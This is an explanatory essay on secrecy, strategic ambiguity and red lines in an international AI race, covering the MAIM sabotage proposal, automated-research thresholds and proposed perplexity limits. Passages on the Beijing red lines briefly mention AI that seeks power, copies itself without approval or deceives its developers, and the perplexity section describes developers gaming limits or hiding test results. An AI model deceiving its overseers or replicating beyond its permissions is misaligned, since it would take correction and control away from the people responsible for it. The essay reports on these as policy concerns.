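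The model also includes a small chance that the weak country's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. This helps explain why a country might hide weapons it has, since revealing them could make it look more dangerous and provoke an attack.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspectors never make mistakes and that the weak country faces only one opponent. They also treat the programme as a single step, although they acknowledge that a half-finished programme might attract an attack. The single-step assumption fits AI especially badly because there is no clear moment at which a country becomes "armed" with it.

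*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* drops the assumption of a single opponent. In its model, one adversary would attack the country if it were weak, and another would attack to stop it from becoming strong. Ambiguity can still be the country's best choice, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

In the years before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought it would embolden his enemies. His ambiguity may have helped deter Iran, but it also helped the United States justify invading.

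### Hiding progress in a race

Two states racing to build the same technology may want to know who is ahead, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge could increase the risk of an AI disaster.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random from 0 to *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins with a working AI. Here *e* stands for enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

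For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. When capabilities are private, strong teams are careful because they expect to win, and most of the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak.

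Total ignorance is safest in both rows, but a government cannot easily avoid knowing what its own laboratories can do. In practice it chooses between secrecy and openness, and the table shows that either can be safer.

The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by letting luck affect the result. A small lead then no longer guarantees victory, so a team gains less by neglecting safety, and openness is safer than secrecy unless a small lead is nearly decisive. The paper suggests that luck matters most early in a technology's development. In 1939 and 1940, for example, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission.

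The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. But the example also counts against the paper's model, in which a state that knows it is far ahead should compete less. The United States learned in 1961 that it was far ahead and still expanded its arsenal to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

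Real people may also take more risks when they learn that they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put volunteers in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Players tended to choose the riskier kind more often both when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that is far behind may give up the race.

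The experiment is suggestive at best. The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, and these patterns come from later exploration. The effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment also did not include a version in which players could hide their progress.

Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence may help more reliably. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moderate amount of this doubt makes a mutual pause rational in more situations, because neither side is sure that the race can be won. Governments could remove this doubt by publicising a breakthrough, but they cannot create it by hiding their own progress from themselves.

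### Showing a secret capability

A state must reveal a military capability to impress a rival with it, but doing so may help the rival find a defence. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a 2020 article on long peacetime competitions, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

Suppose a state can break into a rival's air-defence network through a single software flaw. If it reveals the flaw, the rival can fix it and the state loses its advantage. If the state has an AI system that finds a new flaw every week, it can demonstrate one and keep the rest secret. AI could therefore make some cyber capabilities easier to show, although a rival with a similar system might fix its own flaws just as fast.

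Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* finds that a state might reveal a secret capability in a crisis as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The revelation might also give away more than the state intended. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), responding to Green and Long in *Correspondence*, discuss the danger that such technology will spread.

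States may have reasons other than safety for keeping secrets. A 2008 model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, suggests that states hide their strength to get better bargains even when this makes war more likely.

### Why agreements come late

Secrecy also affects when states are willing to negotiate. States usually wait to limit a technology until at least one of them has it, and *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019) attributes this delay to secrecy. A leading state hides its work to stop others from copying it, but the secrecy also makes it hard to judge how far the others have come. By the time the leader discovers a fast follower, the technology is usually emerging or already in use.

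The leader might have preferred an early agreement if it had known how short its lead would be. Canfil expects early limits to appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that already suspect their lead will be short. He tests this idea using two cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on agreements since 1850. States also delay because they want to keep their options open while a technology is new, according to Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania research centre, which cites Canfil's article *The Opacity Trap* (2026).

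A state leading in AI could easily overestimate its lead. If it thought it was three years ahead but was really six months ahead, it might see no reason to accept limits, even though its negotiating position would be weaker a year later.

### Conditions and conflicts

| What is ambiguous | Safer when | More dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The rival fears a severe response that it can avoid by holding back | Leaders feel bound to carry out a threat they had privately rejected |
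| Threshold | The punishment is severe and the rival expects it | The punishment is mild, or the rival misjudges where the line could be |
| Existence of a weapon | Building it is costly enough that doubt can replace it | Another adversary would attack to stop it |
| Progress in a race | The rivals are close and a small lead would decide the result | Luck matters a lot, or the leader overestimates its lead |
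| Intention | The rival would otherwise be sure of aggression | The rival would otherwise have been reassured |

The threshold example and the commitment trap have conflicting implications for how severe a threat should be. A hidden line deters best when the punishment is severe, but leaders should most fear having to carry out severe punishments. A government could reduce this conflict by threatening severe harm that it would be willing to inflict. For this reason, Sagan recommends clearly promising devastating conventional retaliation, although he accepts that this might deter slightly less than hinting at a nuclear response.

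Baliga and Sjöström's case for hiding weapons is hard to apply to a race. In their model, a weak country arms because it fears an attack, so it may need weapons less if others are unsure of its strength. A state racing for a decisive advantage wants the technology for itself, and hiding its progress does not reduce that desire.

The findings on timing are easier to reconcile. Early in a race, when luck still matters, openness is likely to be safer, and Canfil's argument suggests that states would also find it easier to agree on limits then. Once a small lead could be decisive, showing a close rival who is ahead and by how much might make both sides cut safety further. But neither side can negotiate well without that information, so states that wait until late in the race to negotiate may have to take this risk to end it.

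## Should states announce red lines for AI development?

A public red line would probably work best if it covered something rivals can see from outside, such as an undeclared data centre. Rivals most fear AI that designs better AI without human help, but this is much harder to see and has no obvious starting point. No government appears to have publicly threatened a response to either.

### A threat to sabotage

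The best-known proposal for such a threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out in March 2025. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project before it was finished. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but that doctrine threatens retaliation, while MAIM threatens a preventive attack.

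The argument is that governments would want to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival could impose its will on everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They would also be able to stop it, because the largest AI projects depend on huge above-ground data centres and on companies that guard their secrets poorly. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and spies could still get in. A state that understood this would expect its bid for dominance to fail.

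Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, but that they need clear declarations to keep it stable. Each side's readiness to sabotage should be "common knowledge". Governments should also spell out the ladder of possible responses: spying, covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A government that knew the ladder would be less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper also suggests formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

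*Superintelligence Strategy* gives highest priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

### A line with no clear edge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours stopping the development of more advanced AI, objects that nobody could tell when a state had crossed this line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

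AI's share of research grows gradually, so a state could approach a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. Suppose AI designs 30% of a laboratory's experiments this year, 60% next year and 95% the year after, while one engineer approves the experiments each morning. None of these steps clearly crosses the line, and the government can deny that the research is fully automated because the engineer is still involved. A laboratory could also get close to the line without trying, because a model that writes better software is probably better at AI research too. MIRI adds that a line this close to superintelligence leaves other states little time to react.

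Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They argue that a huge fleet of AIs designing its own successors would clearly justify sabotage, and that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a term like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations. They want governments to keep clarifying the line in talks. If talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed the line.

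The infrastructure example is weak, because rivals may have had other reasons not to black out American cities in peacetime. It also relies on a nuclear threat. A vague red line deters well only when the rival expects a severe punishment, and the lower steps of the MAIM escalation ladder are mild.

Delaney gives a better example. NATO countries have not said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, and Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would fire. But radar can show whether an aircraft has crossed a border, while a laboratory and a foreign government could honestly disagree about how automated the laboratory's research was.

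### What spies might miss

A state also has to know what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that governments would watch chips, data centres and computing power and could miss advances in algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what it had achieved at relatively low cost. The United States could also see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing for superintelligence.

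A government that fears missing a rival's breakthrough is more likely to attack on a false alarm. Suppose it would lose 100 if the rival achieved the breakthrough, but only 10 by launching an attack that was certain to prevent it. It would do better to attack whenever it thought the chance of a breakthrough was above 10%. If it attacked at just over 10%, almost nine in ten of its attacks would be mistakes. The rival could make the same calculation, expect an attack and strike first. AI Frontiers warns of this spiral, and adds that spying to monitor a project can also mean stealing its secrets, which gives each side another reason to hide its work.

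Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and talks would reduce the danger. The analyst David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If it proved faster, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

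They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but they do not fully answer MIRI's point that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, yet without inspections a state cannot reliably tell when to carry out the threat. One way to avoid this problem is to begin with a red line that satellites and sales records can help to monitor.

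### Would the threat stop anyone?

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM would delay American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: a 70% chance that China fears losing its power, a 60% chance that it is willing to act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. China might hold back for fear of American retaliation. It has also issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so Washington might mistake a serious one for a bluff.

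Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If someone damages an AI model, its developers can return to an earlier saved version.

RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state would lose about as much by stopping its own programme as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might decide to take the chance. Suppose a project costs 5 and success is worth 100. Racing is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of working. If the state also expected to lose 50 from attacks on its other assets, whether or not the project succeeded, a 45% chance would be enough to deter it. Threatening those other assets deters much better, but carrying out the threat could start a war.

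Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored both sabotage and demands for openness, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it would be self-defence.

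They add that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would attack it. This undermines their claim that early sabotage could signal a red line. Hendrycks and colleagues value covert sabotage partly because developers might mistake it for an ordinary technical failure. A laboratory that blamed a software fault would learn nothing about anyone's red line, and a government that suspected sabotage might retaliate against the wrong country.

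Lonergan (2025) objects more broadly, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, that it is harder to deter a state from developing a technology than from using it, because nobody can describe a future superintelligence precisely or list reliable signs that one is close. A threat must also come with reassurance that a state will be left alone if it complies, and the people to be deterred may be company executives whose interests differ from their government's. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular contexts. By this reasoning, a warning against using AI agents on nuclear command networks is more likely to work than a warning against building superintelligence.

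### Where a line could go

| Line | What a rival could observe | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large data centres and chip sales | Better algorithms or many small sites |
| Test results | Mostly what the developer reports | Hiding results, or improving the model after the test |
| Automated research | Little without inspectors or spies | Keeping a token human in charge |
| Deployment | Public releases and some uses | Using the model in secret |

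Computing power is the easiest of these to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. MIRI would draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, well before anyone could build superintelligence. A line there would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

Test results are closer to the actual danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one method in which testers measure how much a model helps novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. But developers need tests difficult enough to show what a model cannot do, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few are left. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that people who disagree about the pace of AI can still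 support limits that apply only once a model reaches a threshold, though such limits depend on accurate tests. A rival would also have to consider that the company running the test might want its model to pass.

Automated research is closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Outsiders can study it to some extent. METR, an AI evaluator, has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, but a foreign intelligence agency could expect much less help from the company.

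Public deployment is the easiest event to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the files of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Every government has reason to fear terrorists with such a model, and nobody could recall the files once they were public. But the ban would not stop a state from secretly using such a model to design weapons.

### Limiting perplexity

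The most specific recent proposal for a threshold comes from a company. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests measuring AI progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually quote perplexity's natural logarithm, here about 0.69, and lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

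He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to reach a stated milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

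A perplexity limit has the advantage of capturing gains from more efficient use of computing power, which a limit on chips would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers a perplexity limit because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

However, companies could reach a limit very quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

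On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He objected that perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful results. A limit based on perplexity would therefore push companies to rely more on that stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

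Companies could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development.

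Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 12. If one divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Companies could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters, but they would still need a shared test that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI measures perplexity on its own code.

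A foreign government could not measure a model's perplexity without access to the model, so perplexity would be a poor trigger for sabotage. It might be useful in an agreement between companies with independent auditors.

### Prohibitions without threats

Governments have so far tried to slow rivals' AI mainly through export controls, such as the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In April 2025, MIRI asked why states had not yet gone further and turned to threats or sabotage. Export controls make progress harder, but they include no statement of what would happen if China made that progress anyway.

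Campaigners use "red lines" differently, to mean prohibitions that everyone would accept. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also opposed AI that seeks power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceives its developers about these abilities. The rule on self-improvement would nearly ban an intelligence recursion, but a government that ordered one could say that humans had approved it.

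In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its suggestions included bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI that replicates itself without permission. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

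A proud government can accept a shared prohibition more easily than a threat from its rival. But compliance still has to be verified, and someone has to be willing to act when a powerful state violates the prohibition.

### A public line or a private warning?

Suppose the United States suspects that a Chinese laboratory is about to automate its research. The United States could already have announced a precise red line, such as a limit of 100,000 advanced chips at any site closed to inspectors. It could have said only that it would not tolerate a bid for dominance. Or it could tell Beijing privately which laboratory worries it and why.

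| Form | Probing | False alarms | Loss of face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise public line | The rival can stop just below it | Least likely if both sides can count the same thing | Greatest, because everyone can see who backed down |
| Vague public line | The rival does not know how far it can safely go | Most likely, because innocent work may seem to cross it | Smaller, though leaders may still feel bound to act |
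| Private warning | The rival can ignore it at little public cost to either side | The accused can explain before anyone attacks | Smallest, unless the warning leaks |

The precise line would encourage China to stay just under it by putting 99,000 chips at each of two sites. It would also pressure an American president to act even if the chip count was wrong. The vague line would leave the president more choice, but Chinese officials might not know that American officials saw a new data centre for hospitals as a threat.

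A private warning is the option best suited to poor evidence. China could respond by showing American officials some of the laboratory's records or delaying the project, and neither leader would have to back down in public. But secrecy also makes the warning less believable, because a president who could drop it unnoticed would lose little by bluffing. The United States could make it more believable by revealing some of its intelligence, but that might expose its sources. Allies would not know about the warning, so it would not reassure them.

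Because false alarms are likely in AI, governments have good reason to limit public red lines to things outsiders can check, such as large undeclared data centres and the release of dangerous models. They could raise suspicions about automated research privately. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry such warnings, but only if both governments treated a suspicion about a laboratory as an incident worth discussing.
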